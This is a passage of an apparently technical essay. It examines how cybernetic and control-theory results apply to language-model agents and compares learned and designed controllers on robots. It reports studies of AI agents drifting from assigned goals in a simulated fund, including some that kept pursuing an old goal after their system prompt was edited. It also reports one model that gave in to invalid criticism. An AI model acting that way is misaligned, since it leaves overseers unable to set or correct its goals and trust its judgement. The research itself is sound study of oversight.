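The stability proofs for learned policies relied on knowledge of the plant that nobody has for a codebase or a website. Several researchers have still tried to apply cybernetic theorems to language-model agents, but each theorem has conditions that an agent may not meet.

### The context as the state

Wang and colleagues describe an agent with two rules:

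> next context = update(context, action, observation)
> action = a random draw from the model's outputs, given the context

Wang and colleagues describe the model as the regulator, the context (the text the model receives at each step) as the state of the system, and tool results as the feedback. They write that this description makes the match with cybernetics "precise".

The description is precise but excludes almost nothing. Any program that keeps a record and acts on it fits the two rules. So does an agent that ignores every test result, because the rules don't require the action to change when the observation does. The classical feedback law, which the paper also quotes, multiplies the error signal by a gain. The paper's agent model has no set point, error signal or gain, which are the subject of most theorems about feedback loops.

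It's also unclear what the agent regulates. In the general model, the state is the context, which is the agent's own record, but when Wang and colleagues turn to coding, they use the same symbol for the codebase. If someone edits a file after the agent has read it, the two differ, because the context still holds the old version.

Wang and colleagues adapt Ashby's two feedback loops to correct goal drift. A fast inner loop keeps the agent's goal inside a "stability region", for instance by putting the original task back into the context every 20 to 50 steps. If the agent keeps leaving the region, a slow outer loop revises the region itself. In Ashby's homeostat, the outer loop changed the connections between the units but kept the limits fixed, so repeated failure led the machine to try another way of meeting the same limits. An agent built to Wang and colleagues' plan could instead end up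 with a new goal. They want safeguards, such as asking a human, but the homeostat is not evidence that changing the goal works.

### Counting responses

Ashby's law of requisite variety limits what a regulator can achieve by counting its responses. Suppose that one of eight disturbances occurs, and the regulator sees which one and picks response A or B. This made-up table gives the outcome, labelled *a* to *h*, in each case:

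| Disturbance | Outcome under A | Outcome under B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **a** | e |
| 2 | **b** | f |
| 3 | **c** | g |
| 4 | **d** | h |
| 5 | e | **a** |
| 6 | f | **b** |
| 7 | g | **c** |
| 8 | h | **d** |

A regulator that picks the responses in bold gets four different outcomes, the fewest any rule can achieve. With two responses for eight disturbances, any rule must use the same response for at least four disturbances. No outcome appears twice in the same column, so those disturbances lead to at least four different outcomes. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Holding the outcome to a single value would take eight responses here. Wang and colleagues state the law in logarithms, so the division becomes a subtraction. In this example, three bits of disturbance minus one bit of response leaves two bits of outcome.

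The argument works only if, under any one response, different disturbances give different outcomes. Wang and colleagues leave this condition out, and without it the law is false. For example, if response A gave outcome *a* for every disturbance, a regulator whose only response was A would have perfect control.

Agents with tools often have responses like that. A coding agent that restores a file from its last saved version gets the same file back whether the damage was one of eight possible edits or one of eight million. The condition is more plausible when each disturbance needs its own response, as when eight customers ask eight different questions. So the law applies to only some of an agent's tasks.

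A thermostat has only two responses but copes with any number of temperatures, partly because every temperature near 65°F counts as the same outcome and partly because it acts repeatedly. Ten on-or-off decisions in a row make 1,024 possible sequences. Retrying helps an agent in the same way. Suppose eight faults all produce the message "build failed" and each needs a different repair. The agent can't be sure of fixing the build in one attempt, but in eight it can try every repair, provided the wrong ones do no damage.

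Wang and colleagues adapt Ashby's law by requiring that the variety of an agent's outputs and the variety of its internal states each be at least as great as the variety of its environment. Taken literally, this requirement rules out every agent. A context of a million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can hold about 17 million bits, while a one-terabyte disk holds 8 trillion. Yet an agent can easily rename a file on that disk. The relevant variety is the number of kinds of situation that need different treatment, which nobody can count until the task is specified. Their practical advice is still sound, though a developer wouldn't need the law to see that an agent limited to editing text can't repair a fault that requires installing a missing package.

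### What the good regulator theorem proves

Conant and Ashby (1970) made a bolder claim in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. In their set-up, events in the system and actions by the regulator jointly determine an outcome. They judged success by the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how spread out the outcomes are. Entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs and one bit if there are two equally likely outcomes. The best regulator is the one that makes this entropy as low as possible when the frequencies of the system's events are fixed.

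The proof is short:

1. Suppose that, in one and the same situation, the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome 1 and sometimes an action that leads to outcome 2.
2. Shifting some probability towards the commoner outcome lowers the entropy. For example, going from 50:50 to 60:40 lowers it from 1 bit to 0.97. So this regulator wasn't the best.
3. In each situation, then, all of the best regulator's actions lead to the same outcome. Dropping all but one of these actions costs nothing and makes the regulator simpler.

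The remaining rule assigns one action to each situation, and Conant and Ashby call it a model. "Turn the furnace on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm" qualifies. Such a rule doesn't have to predict anything or represent how the furnace heats the room. Many situations can share an action, and if one action suits them all, the "model" consists of that action alone. The theorem also allows equally good regulators that aren't models even in this sense. Conant and Ashby describe these as unnecessarily complex.

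Low entropy doesn't guarantee success either, since an airport where every plane crashes has an outcome entropy of zero. Conant and Ashby began with a set of good outcomes, then switched to entropy because it also works for outcomes that people can sort into kinds but can't measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl. They admitted that an author who chooses definitions freely might seem able to prove almost anything, including the claim in their own title.

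Later readers have criticized the paper harshly. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth called its title and summary perhaps "the most misleading" he had seen on a mathematics paper. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that the definition of a model covers systems that don't use one, so the theorem is no evidence that agents need models. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings. These criticisms seem mathematically right to me, and they are enough to rule out citing the theorem as proof that a capable AI agent has an internal representation of the world.

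Conant and Ashby's paper also distinguishes two ways of regulating, a distinction that is more useful for agents. A cow's brain responds if the blood cools. If cold air blows on the cow, nerves in the skin detect it and the body produces more heat before the blood cools. Conant and Ashby called the first method error-controlled and thought it inferior, because some error must occur before the regulator can act. A coding agent that waits for a test to fail is error-controlled. It could instead look up which other files use a function before changing it. Wang and colleagues suggest going further by simulating a destructive command before running it, which requires a model that can actually predict the command's effects.

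### Models that an observer supplies, and models that a test recovers

*A “Good” Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) proposes using Conant and Ashby's theorem as a basis for world models, which are compressed internal representations of an environment. The article, published in *Philosophical Transactions A* in May 2026, adds another internal model that observes the system and supervises the regulator. It also discusses physical systems that don't fit the idea of a regulator closely matched to what it regulates, especially in unfamiliar conditions. The proposal relies on one-to-one mappings between regulator and system, but Conant and Ashby's proof provides only a mapping in which many situations may lead to the same action. So it's better to read the article as a suggestion for designers than as a stronger theorem.

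Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a new theorem with a different meaning of "model". They start with a set of good joint states of the agent and environment. The agent is a good regulator if this set has a non-empty subset that the system never leaves once inside. An observer can then interpret each of the agent's internal states as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in that subset. They prove that these beliefs always update consistently as the agent acts and senses, and that the agent always "believes" its goal is satisfied.

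Virgo and colleagues' theorem covers every good regulator in their setting of deterministic systems and discrete time steps, even a doorstop. Because a doorstop has only one internal state, the belief attributed to it is always that the door is within the acceptable range and will stay there. They accept this and call such models trivial. A detective who eliminates suspects one by one would instead be attributed a model that changes with the evidence. Virgo and colleagues stress that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent, and they reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers must begin by building a model.

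Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result much closer to the claim in Conant and Ashby's title. Their agent is given a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. If the agent does nearly as well as possible on all goals up to some depth, anyone who can query it can work out the probabilities that govern its environment.

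The method is to offer the agent a choice between two bets. For example, suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 30% of tries. The researcher gives the robot the goal of either pressing the green button and then having the door open on at most *k* of the next 100 tries, or pressing the red button and then having it open on more than *k*. A competent robot presses red when *k* is small and green when *k* is large. It switches near *k* = 30, so the researcher can infer the 30% without looking inside the robot.

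The recovered probabilities get more accurate as the goals get deeper. Richens and colleagues' bound puts the estimate for the door within about 0.065 of the true probability at a depth of 101 if the robot always does as well as possible, and within about 0.09 if it manages only half the best possible success rate. They also tested a simplified method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

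A second theorem concerns agents that are optimal only for goals they must reach in a single step. Their behaviour puts no limits on what the environment's probabilities could be. This fits the thermostat, which needs no forecast. An agent is forced to encode a model when it must achieve many different goals that each take several steps, which regulation alone doesn't require.

Language models' outputs are usually partly random, but Richens and colleagues assumed a deterministic agent that sees its whole environment. Cifuentes (2026) removes both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. The result for randomised agents requires a success rate of more than half the best possible, and the recovered world model is less accurate.

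Other assumptions fit language-model agents badly. The environment must be finite, its rules must not change, and every state must be reachable from every other, so nothing the agent does can be irreversible. An agent that deletes the only copy of a database breaks this last assumption, and a safety team would most like to predict that kind of action. Scale is also a problem, because the environment with 20 states already has 2,000 probabilities to recover (20 × 20 × 5), and a codebase has far too many states to list. Richens and colleagues also point out that they prove the model exists in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan.

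A controller may not need a detailed model of the system it controls. Recht's *Small World Models* (2026) gives an example of two systems that behave quite differently when left alone but identically under the same feedback rule. Two systems can also look alike in open-loop tests but differ catastrophically once a controller is connected. Recht doubts that these catastrophic cases are common, but they are a reason not to judge an agent's world model only by how well it predicts recorded data.

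### When the agent changes its own controller

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, study AI agents inside physical control loops, such as those of vehicles and robots. They define agency as the authority to change parts of the controller while it runs, and distinguish five levels:

| Level | What the agent can change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | A fixed control law |
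| 2 | Its memory and the controller's parameters | A gain that adapts |
| 3 | Which ready-made controller or tool is in use | Calling a path planner when the predicted error is large |
| 4 | How the components connect | Inserting a state estimator before the controller |
| 5 | The objective and the design | Replanning the goal |

Each level includes the powers of the levels below it. By this definition, a system can be fully autonomous but have no agency; a thermostat is one example.

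The extra powers can interact badly. Suppose a made-up plant has two deviations, *x* and *y*. At each step, controller A replaces *y* with twice *x* and sets *x* to zero, while controller B replaces *x* with twice *y* and sets *y* to zero. Either controller alone removes any deviation within two steps. But if the agent alternates between them, starting with A when *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, the deviation grows to 2, then 4, then 8. Keeping each controller for two steps before switching would prevent this growth.

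Eslami and Yu express this as a condition on rates. Without adaptation, delay or switching, each controller shrinks the deviation at some rate. Adaptation and delay both reduce that rate. A switch can cause a sudden jump, so the system needs enough time between switches to recover. They prove that the system is stable if the original rate of decay exceeds the combined effects of adaptation, delay and switching.

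The simulated example has a decay rate of 0.609 per second. Adaptation subtracts 0.8 times its speed from that rate, delay subtracts 2.5 times its length in seconds, and switching subtracts 0.79 divided by the average number of seconds between switches. If the adaptation speed is 0.3, the delay is 0.08 seconds and the agent switches every four seconds, the amounts subtracted are 0.24, 0.20 and 0.20. Any two of these total less than 0.609, but all three total 0.64, so the proof no longer guarantees stability. The system might still be stable, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

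The simulations used small linear systems and no language model. The system settled in a run where the margin left in the budget was 0.217, and diverged in one where it was −4.662. The second run is weak evidence for a joint effect of adaptation and switching, because adaptation alone used 2.8 and switching alone used 1.97, each several times the whole budget.

A map of many runs with different delays and switching times is better evidence. It shows that a longer delay requires a longer wait between switches. With no delay, the theoretical threshold is 1.30 seconds. Eslami and Yu give the simulated threshold as about 1.2 seconds in their text and about 1.35 in a caption, so the agreement is only approximate. In a further simulation, two controller designs each stabilised the plant on their own, but switching between them too often made it unstable.

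To prevent rapid switching, they also propose a gap between the switch-on and switch-off points, as in household thermostats. If an agent's score for choosing between two controllers can change by at most 1 per second, and the agent switches only when the score passes +0.7 or −0.7, its switches are at least 1.4 seconds apart.

The theorem for all five levels relies on assumptions that contradict each other unless the variables that describe the goal are always zero. Its measure of distance from rest combines the plant's state, the agent's memory, the adapting parameters and these goal variables. One assumption requires this distance to shrink towards zero while the parameters and the goal stay fixed, but a goal variable fixed at 1 keeps it above zero forever. Measuring only the plant's state and the agent's memory would repair the proof, but the theorem would then apply only if the plant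 returned to the same resting point whatever the agent's goal was. It would not cover an agent that chose a new resting point, which is the main worry about an agent that can rewrite its own objective.

Their model includes a term for ambiguity in language, but they set it to zero and leave it for future work. They also acknowledge the constants in the budget may be hard to establish for a language model.

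### Text has no natural distance

The main objection to applying stability theory to language-model agents is that there is no agreed way to subtract an agent's current state from its goal. A thermostat set to 65 degrees can subtract a reading of 55, but there is no agreed equivalent for an agent told to "fix the failing tests" when two of the three tests pass. Without subtraction there is no error signal, and without a measure of distance it is hard to define a gain or to say whether a disturbed agent is returning to its task.

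The number of failed tests doesn't reliably measure how far an agent is from a solution, because one deep fault can be harder to fix than three typing mistakes. Wang and colleagues propose flagging drift in a research agent when the similarity between its latest query and the original question falls below a threshold, but they define neither the similarity measure nor the threshold. Similar wording is a poor guide, because "delete the backups" and "don't delete the backups" differ by one word and call for opposite actions.

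That example also shows the difficulty with gain. Many stability proofs assume that a small change in the input causes only a proportionally small change in the output, a property called Lipschitz continuity. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of language models in control systems, lists the lack of this property and of bounded outputs among the main differences between language models and earlier learned controllers. If there are finitely many prompts and the outputs have numerical values, some bound always exists, but it has to allow for the largest jump that any one-word change can cause, so it may be too loose to prove anything useful.

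One reply is that some cybernetic results don't need a measure of distance. Conant and Ashby wrote that their sets need no metric, and the law of requisite variety only requires counting possibilities. Virgo and colleagues' closed sets look more promising for safety. If a harness blocks every command that would write outside one folder, the agent can't change files elsewhere, whatever text the model produces. Proving this requires a list of permitted actions but no measure of distance. Wang and colleagues recommend a rule of this type, under which a destructive command runs only with high confidence and human approval. The rule works only if the harness recognises which commands are destructive. Results like these can show that an agent stays within limits, but not that it is getting closer to finishing its task.

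Another reply is to create a numerical score. In *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026), one language model scores the reasoning of others from 0 to 1 for logic, evidence, attention to alternatives and causal argument. The target is 0.8, so an average score of 0.6 gives an error of 0.2. A PID controller turns the error into a correction, such as a more adversarial prompt or a request for better evidence. Chang and Geng prove that the correction stays bounded if the gains are small enough. They also prove that the discussion ends after a limited number of rounds if disagreement between the models shrinks by a fixed fraction each round.

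Neither proof shows that the reasoning improves, because the controller regulates only the score, which can be a poor measure of the reasoning. In Chang and Geng's experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet seemed good at telling valid criticism from invalid when GPT-4o was the judge, but judging by the stronger GPT-5.2 showed that it often gave in to criticism whether or not it was valid.

### Proven controllers and borrowed vocabulary

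Du and Chan respond by keeping the language model out of the fast loop. A conventional controller holds the plant steady, and the language model adjusts the controller's settings every few seconds or minutes. The settings are numbers, so distance is no longer a problem at that point.

The doubling plant from earlier, whose next state is 2*x* + *u*, shows how strong a guarantee this arrangement can give. Suppose a language model picks the gain, and the harness rejects any value outside the range 1.2 to 2.8 and keeps the previous one. The deviation then shrinks by at least a fifth at every step, whatever gains the model picks. This guarantee comes entirely from the safe range, which an engineer worked out.

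Without such a filter, Du and Chan have to assume a limit on the model's errors. They treat a hallucination (a plausible but false output) as a disturbance that is unlikely to exceed a certain size. If the inner loop tolerates disturbances of that size, the whole system stays near its target. They call this "a design template, not a theorem", because each application needs its own limit. An error that is unlikely on a single call becomes likely over a long run. If one call in a thousand produces an error above the limit and the calls are independent, the chance of at least one such error in a thousand calls is 63%.

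The survey sorts existing systems by what the language model does:

| The model's role | Example | What someone can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Writes code or plans offline, for checking before use | LLM4PLC, which writes programs for industrial controllers | Whatever the checks prove |
| Adjusts goals or settings above a proven controller | SayCan, which filters a robot's plans for feasibility | Stability of the inner loop |
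| Chooses the actions itself | RT-2, which outputs robot movements directly | Very little |

A coding agent that edits files and runs commands belongs in the last row. The only limits on it are those its harness enforces, because it has no proven controller underneath.

Du and Chan also match the faults of language models to familiar faults in networked control. Slow responses correspond to delay, failed calls to lost packets, and output in tokens to rounding. The match for delay is close because the cause of a delay doesn't matter, and engineers can use existing proofs if the plant has known equations. Treating hallucinations as bounded disturbances remains an analogy until somebody measures the bound. Du and Chan name the widespread lack of stability proofs as the field's central open problem.

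Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, survey the same overlap between fields more broadly, including the use of control theory to steer a model's outputs. They describe reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models on people's preferences, as a control loop in which the learning algorithm is the controller, the language model is the system under control and human feedback is the signal. Wang and colleagues instead treat the language model as the regulator. Both descriptions are reasonable, because Nosrati and colleagues are describing the training loop and Wang and colleagues the action loop. But a proof that training converges wouldn't show that the trained agent is stable when it acts, and neither paper proves convergence or stability.

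## Experiments that set learned controllers against designed ones

Proofs about learned controllers hold only for plants that meet their assumptions, so engineers also test learned and designed controllers on the same machine or simulator. The outcome depends on the prior knowledge of the plant built into each controller and on what the experimenters measure. The results are good evidence about the disturbances tested and much weaker evidence about larger or different ones. They are weaker still as evidence about a coding agent, because each of these plants has a physical quantity, such as an angle or a distance, that software can compare with a target.

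### Two small plants in 2018

Recht tested several methods on linear plants whose coefficients the methods had to discover. All the methods learned from data, but the model-based ones calculated their controllers much as an engineer would.

The first plant was a mass that the controller had to push to a target position without using much force. Certainty equivalence needed only one trial of ten steps to produce a model correct to three digits and a nearly optimal controller. Least-squares policy iteration, which learns a Q function, did just as well with ten steps. Policy gradient needed thousands of times as much data, and Recht couldn't get it to converge without two standard refinements.

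The second plant was an idealised data centre with three heat sources, each with its own cooler. Without cooling, the temperatures grow by up to 2.4% a step. An instability this slow is easy to miss. On its own, each source's temperature multiplies by 1.01 per step, and a method that estimates 0.99 instead will treat the source as cooling by itself and use little power to cool it.

Certainty equivalence often led to this kind of mistake and produced controllers that didn't stabilise the plant. Recht got reliable results by also estimating how wrong the model might be, then designing a controller that would work for any plant within that margin. The model-free methods found no decent controller even with ten times as much data. Least-squares policy iteration now did worse than random search, probably because it needs a stabilising controller in every round.

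As in Tu and Recht's comparison, the plants really were linear, which favoured the model-based methods.

### An underwater vehicle above a pipeline

*A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (Chin, Venkateshkumar and Zhang, 2026) compared ten controllers on a simulated underwater vehicle with eight thrusters. The vehicle had to follow a ten-metre, L-shaped pipeline at a distance of 1.2 metres. A run failed if the vehicle hit a rock or the seafloor, came within a metre of the pipe, turned over, left the area or ran out of time. Each controller made 30 runs, with small changes to the rocks and the starting position.

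One of the designed controllers used **feedback linearisation**, which cancels the plant's own behaviour. On the doubling plant, where the next state is 2*x* + *u*, it would apply −2*x* to cancel the doubling, then add whatever push the designer wanted. On the vehicle, it calculates the forces from drag, buoyancy and the vehicle's motion, and commands enough thrust to cancel them. The vehicle then behaves like a simple mass, which is easy to steer. The controller had the exact equations and parameters that the simulator used, which no engineer has for a real vehicle.

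Two of the learned controllers came from policy gradient methods that limit how much each update can change the policy, because a few lucky runs could otherwise ruin a working policy. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) limits the average difference between the old and new action probabilities. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) instead removes the incentive for large changes. Once an update has made a good action 20% more likely, further increases in its probability do not improve the training objective. Neither policy was given the equations. Each learned from 20 million simulated steps, or about 12 days of driving, which took less than ten minutes to compute.

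| Controller | Use of the true dynamics | Runs completed | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback linearisation | To calculate every action | 100% | 0.231 m |
| Model predictive control | To simulate possible plans | 80% | 0.177 m |
| PID | None | 100% | 0.215 m |
| PPO | As a training simulator | 100% | 0.146 m |
| TRPO | As a training simulator | 100% | 0.142 m |
| DDPG (another learning method) | As a training simulator | 63% | 0.375 m |
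| TD3 (a refinement of DDPG) | As a training simulator | 0% | 0.055 m |

Chin and colleagues write that feedback linearisation was at least as accurate as PPO and TRPO, but in their results its error is about 60% larger. Even PID, which uses no model, tracked slightly better than feedback linearisation. Model predictive control also had the true equations, but it planned only one second ahead and probably had difficulty at the corner. So exact knowledge of the plant didn't determine the ranking. The error score also partly reflects how quickly each controller corrected its starting position, because every run began about 0.7 metres too far from the pipe.

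TD3 had the smallest tracking error but never finished the course. It followed the first half of the pipe almost perfectly, then stayed at the corner until time ran out. A ranking by tracking error alone would have put it first. An earlier version of the scoring gave vehicles credit for pipe they had skipped. In one run, a vehicle cut the corner and was credited with 9.31 of the 10 metres, though it never came within 1.86 metres of the bend. Chin and colleagues corrected this before making the comparison.

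Each controller came from a single training or tuning run, the water had no current, and the policies were tested on the same equations they were trained on. The comparison therefore can't show how well feedback linearisation works with a wrong model. da Silva Lima and Bessa (2026), in *Learning-Based Control of a Single-DOF Aero System*, tested this case on a simulated rotor rig that tilts about one axis. They gave the controller less than half the true moment of inertia and a thrust constant 40% too low. A policy then learned a correction, which they kept within fixed limits so that the tracking error would stay bounded whatever the policy learned.

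Over 100 runs, feedback linearisation combined with learning followed a moving target more closely than feedback linearisation alone, using similar voltages. Learning can evidently repair a bad model, but the comparison didn't include a conventional adaptive controller, which might have done as well.

### Legged robots and drones

In 2018 Recht thought simulated walking looked considerably better with model predictive control than it usually did with reinforcement learning. Several tests from 2025 suggest the opposite.

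*MOBIUS* (2025) describes a two-legged robot that can also crawl, climb and roll. Its designers compared model predictive control with a learned policy by giving the standing robot harder and harder pushes, each lasting a tenth of a second. The model-based controller failed when the pushes reached about 0.05 metres per second, while the learned policy was still stable at 0.25. The policy also followed sideways and turning commands more accurately, though it was slightly worse at holding a forward speed. The paper attributes the model-based controller's weaker results to errors that build up in its predictions because the robot is asymmetric and hard to model.

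A policy that learns in a simulator also depends on a model. The difference may be that a training simulator can include details that are hard to handle in a planner, which must finish its calculations many times a second. *Mechanical Intelligence-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Humanoids with Parallel Actuation* (2025) supports this explanation.

*Mechanical Intelligence-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Humanoids with Parallel Actuation* compares a learned policy with model predictive control on a humanoid robot called BRUCE. The policy was trained in a simulator that reproduced the closed linkages in the robot's legs. On the real robot, the learned policy chose actions 50 times a second and the model predictive controller 500 times a second. After a pull of 0.38 metres per second, the learned policy took some steps and steadied the torso within five seconds. The model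 predictive controller handled disturbances poorly and had to keep stepping. But learned policies were brittle on the real robot when their simulator left out backlash, the slack in the mechanism.

In *Learning a Vision-Based Footstep Planner for Hierarchical Walking Control* (2025), a learned planner chooses where a walking robot puts its feet. The learned planners followed the commanded speed more closely than model predictive control on every simulated terrain, and succeeded more often on stairs and slopes. They also had fewer hard collisions (over 1,000 newtons) and recovered from them better. The recovery behaviour carried over to the real robot, although it sometimes got stuck between obstacles and stepped in place.

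These papers all present a learned controller, so their model-based rivals may have had less tuning. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2025) examines that problem with a drone whose fixed arm has to follow a path. It finds that several common inequalities between the two controllers can each lead to a wrong conclusion. It also compares the best version of each under equal conditions. The geometric controller, which engineers derive from the equations of motion, had the smaller steady error and did better on slow tasks. The learned controller responded better to changes, so it did better on agile tasks. Pushing a robot tests its response to a sudden change, which may partly explain why learning does so well in the legged tests.

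### From the simulator to the machine

Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, trained two policies to balance a pendulum on a cart. The policies used the same learning algorithm and earned a point for every hundredth of a second that the pendulum stayed nearly upright and the cart near the centre of its track. One policy learned on a detailed model of the laboratory apparatus, and the other on a linear model that left out friction in the cart and hinge and some of the rotational energy.

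In simulation, the second policy kept the pendulum up even on the detailed model, although the cart strayed slightly past its limit. In the laboratory, it failed in three of five runs even though nobody touched the apparatus. The pendulum fell after five seconds in one run, and the cart left the track after about four seconds in another and about 30 in a third. In the other two runs, the pendulum stayed up for more than 40 seconds while the cart shook back and forth. The policy from the detailed model balanced the real pendulum and recovered from taps that tilted it by up to about 14 degrees.

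Simulating a wider range of starting states would have given some warning. Xu and Tran tried about 81,000 starting states on the detailed model, and the first policy stabilised 57% of them and the second 20%. They searched around states that had already worked, so these percentages are useful only for comparing the policies. The missing friction was harder to notice, because the omitted quantities seemed to matter little when no controller was connected. But under the second policy, the cart's friction was the fifth most influential of 12 parameters, compared with ninth under the first.

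Both controllers were neural networks, so the experiment provides evidence about the quality of the model but little evidence about how learned controllers compare with designed ones. An LQR controller calculated from the same frictionless model would have been a useful third case.

But more detail doesn't always help. In *Reticulating Splines*, Recht mentions work on autonomous driving in which a crude model with infrequent updates did as well as a more accurate one. Certain parts of a model have to be right, and designers usually can't tell in advance which. Recht also warns that a policy can learn quirks of the simulator that don't exist in the real world. In practice, engineers try the policy on the machine, see what goes wrong, amend the simulator and train again.

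Replanning during use may reduce the problem, because each new plan starts from sensor readings rather than the model's predictions. *RL-Augmented MPC for Non-Gaited Legged and Hybrid Locomotion* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with model predictive control, which replans in this way. In tests on flat ground, the combined controller transferred from simulation to real robots weighing 50 to 120 kilograms without further training or random variation of the simulator's settings.

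### A designed controller behind a learned one

A **run-time safety filter** checks each action before it reaches the plant and replaces actions that look dangerous. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, tested one in simulation. Their learned policy chooses a push and also how long to hold it before checking the plant again. Longer intervals save sensing and communication but leave more time for something to go wrong. The filter works as follows:

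1. A linear model predicts the tilt at the end of the chosen interval.
2. If the predicted tilt is within a limit, the learned action goes ahead.
3. Otherwise an LQR controller takes over and acts at the shortest interval.

The limit is below the tilt at which the LQR controller would need more force than the motor can supply. A harness that screens a coding agent's commands has a similar structure but no equation to predict what a command will do.

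The designed controller always uses the LQR action and holds it for as long as its model predicts that the deviation will shrink fast enough. With the correct masses, both controllers kept a pendulum, a cart-pole and a drone moving in a vertical plane stable. On the pendulum, the learned policy acted about half as often but let it swing about 23 times as far on average.

Haroon and colleagues then made the plants 30% lighter without changing either controller's settings. The lighter pendulum and cart-pole moved faster than the model predicted, and the designed scheme lost control of both. The learned policy stayed stable, and the filter overrode it on 30% of steps for the pendulum and 14% for the cart-pole. Both schemes coped with the lighter drone and with plants that were 30% heavier.

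This is a good result for the combination of learned policy and filter, but weaker evidence for learning. The designed scheme had no filter, and the filter's backup is also a designed controller with the same wrong mass in its model. It probably succeeded because it acted more often. Training with random masses between 0.6 and 1.4 times the nominal value gives better evidence for learning. With the light plants, the filter then never overrode the policy on the pendulum and overrode it on only 0.2% of cart-pole steps, though those masses were within the range the policy had trained on.

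The override rate also measures how much the system relies on each controller. Under a constant torque equal to a quarter of the motor's maximum, the filter overrode the learned policy on 89% of the pendulum's steps. Every run ended safely, but mostly because of the LQR controller.

A penalty worked poorly in place of the filter. When Haroon and colleagues only penalised actions that the model predicted would break the limit, the drone's best policy still had a hard-violation rate of 35%.

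For the three simpler plants, they proved that the backup never increases a weighted measure of the deviation in the linear model if the motor has enough force. The proof fails for a drone moving in three dimensions, because some deviations grow by 19% a step even when the backup's command is held for the shortest interval. The learned policy flew this drone through every test, including those with the mass 30% off, and the filter never intervened. If a disturbance were large enough to trigger the filter, it would switch control to a backup that has no stability guarantee.

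## Experiments on language models and agents

A language-model agent gets its goal as a sentence, so to test whether it keeps to that goal, researchers have to build a task in which software can score each action for or against it. Most of the evidence comes from artificial tasks of this kind. Prompt wording, or the agent's tendency to continue whatever is already in its record, can explain many of the results even if the agent isn't regulating its behavior toward the goal.

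### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, gave the agent the goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each stock served one goal or the other. Every quarter the agent received market data, along with news articles and emails that contained arguments for the goal it had not been given, but no direct order to switch.

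**Goal drift** is the gradual departure of an agent's behaviour from its assigned goal. Arike and colleagues measured it by comparing an agent's behaviour under pressure with its behaviour in a run without pressure. If the agent put 80% of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini over 30 quarters, with 20 random seeds.

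When the prompt only stated the goal, all four models drifted. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. The drift nearly disappeared when Arike and colleagues added a few sentences telling the agent that the stated goal was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other goal completely.

So ambiguous wording probably explains much of the first result. A human manager who was told to maximise profits and then got emails from the fund's stakeholders asking for lower emissions might reasonably conclude that the owners had changed their minds. A thermostat doesn't have this problem because only the dial sets its set point, but an agent reads its goal, its measurements and other people's opinions in the same stream of text and has to work out which is which.

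### Turning the dial

Changing the goal partway through is a harder test. Arike and colleagues told agents to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then go back to minimising emissions, using the stronger wording throughout. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases after the switch, even when the profit phase had lasted 64 quarters and filled over 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 quarters. The models were generally worse at selling their old holdings than at buying the right new ones.

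*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on models from 2025, with ten seeds for each experiment. The models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the last two both with and without a reasoning mode. Under pressure alone, and with an even more explicit prompt, all of them showed practically no drift over 30 quarters.

In their most direct test, they changed the goal after 15 quarters from maximising profit to minimising emissions. They did this by editing the system prompt, without announcing the change or altering the rest of the record. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched to the new goal, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually did in its reasoning mode. Without reasoning, Sonnet consistently kept pursuing the old goal, and so did Qwen3.

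Unlike a thermostat, which has no record of old settings, a language model can weigh a new instruction against the history in its context. Here the edited prompt contradicted the 15 quarters of behaviour below it, which is unusual input for a model. The models that failed may have missed the edit, or they may have treated the record as better evidence of what the user wanted. Menon and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

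They also checked whether drift is just weak obedience to the system prompt, by adding a user message that contradicted it. Obedience turned out to be a poor guide to whether a model will drift. Both GPT-5 models followed the system prompt in every run. The Gemini models mostly followed the user, although they had switched goals reliably in the other test. Qwen3 was the most obedient after the GPT-5 models but drifted in several experiments.

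### The agent's own record as a disturbance

Long context is an obvious possible cause of drift, because the goal gets further away as the record grows. Arike and colleagues tested this by replacing the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. This produced much less drift in nearly all cases, so distance alone explains little of it.

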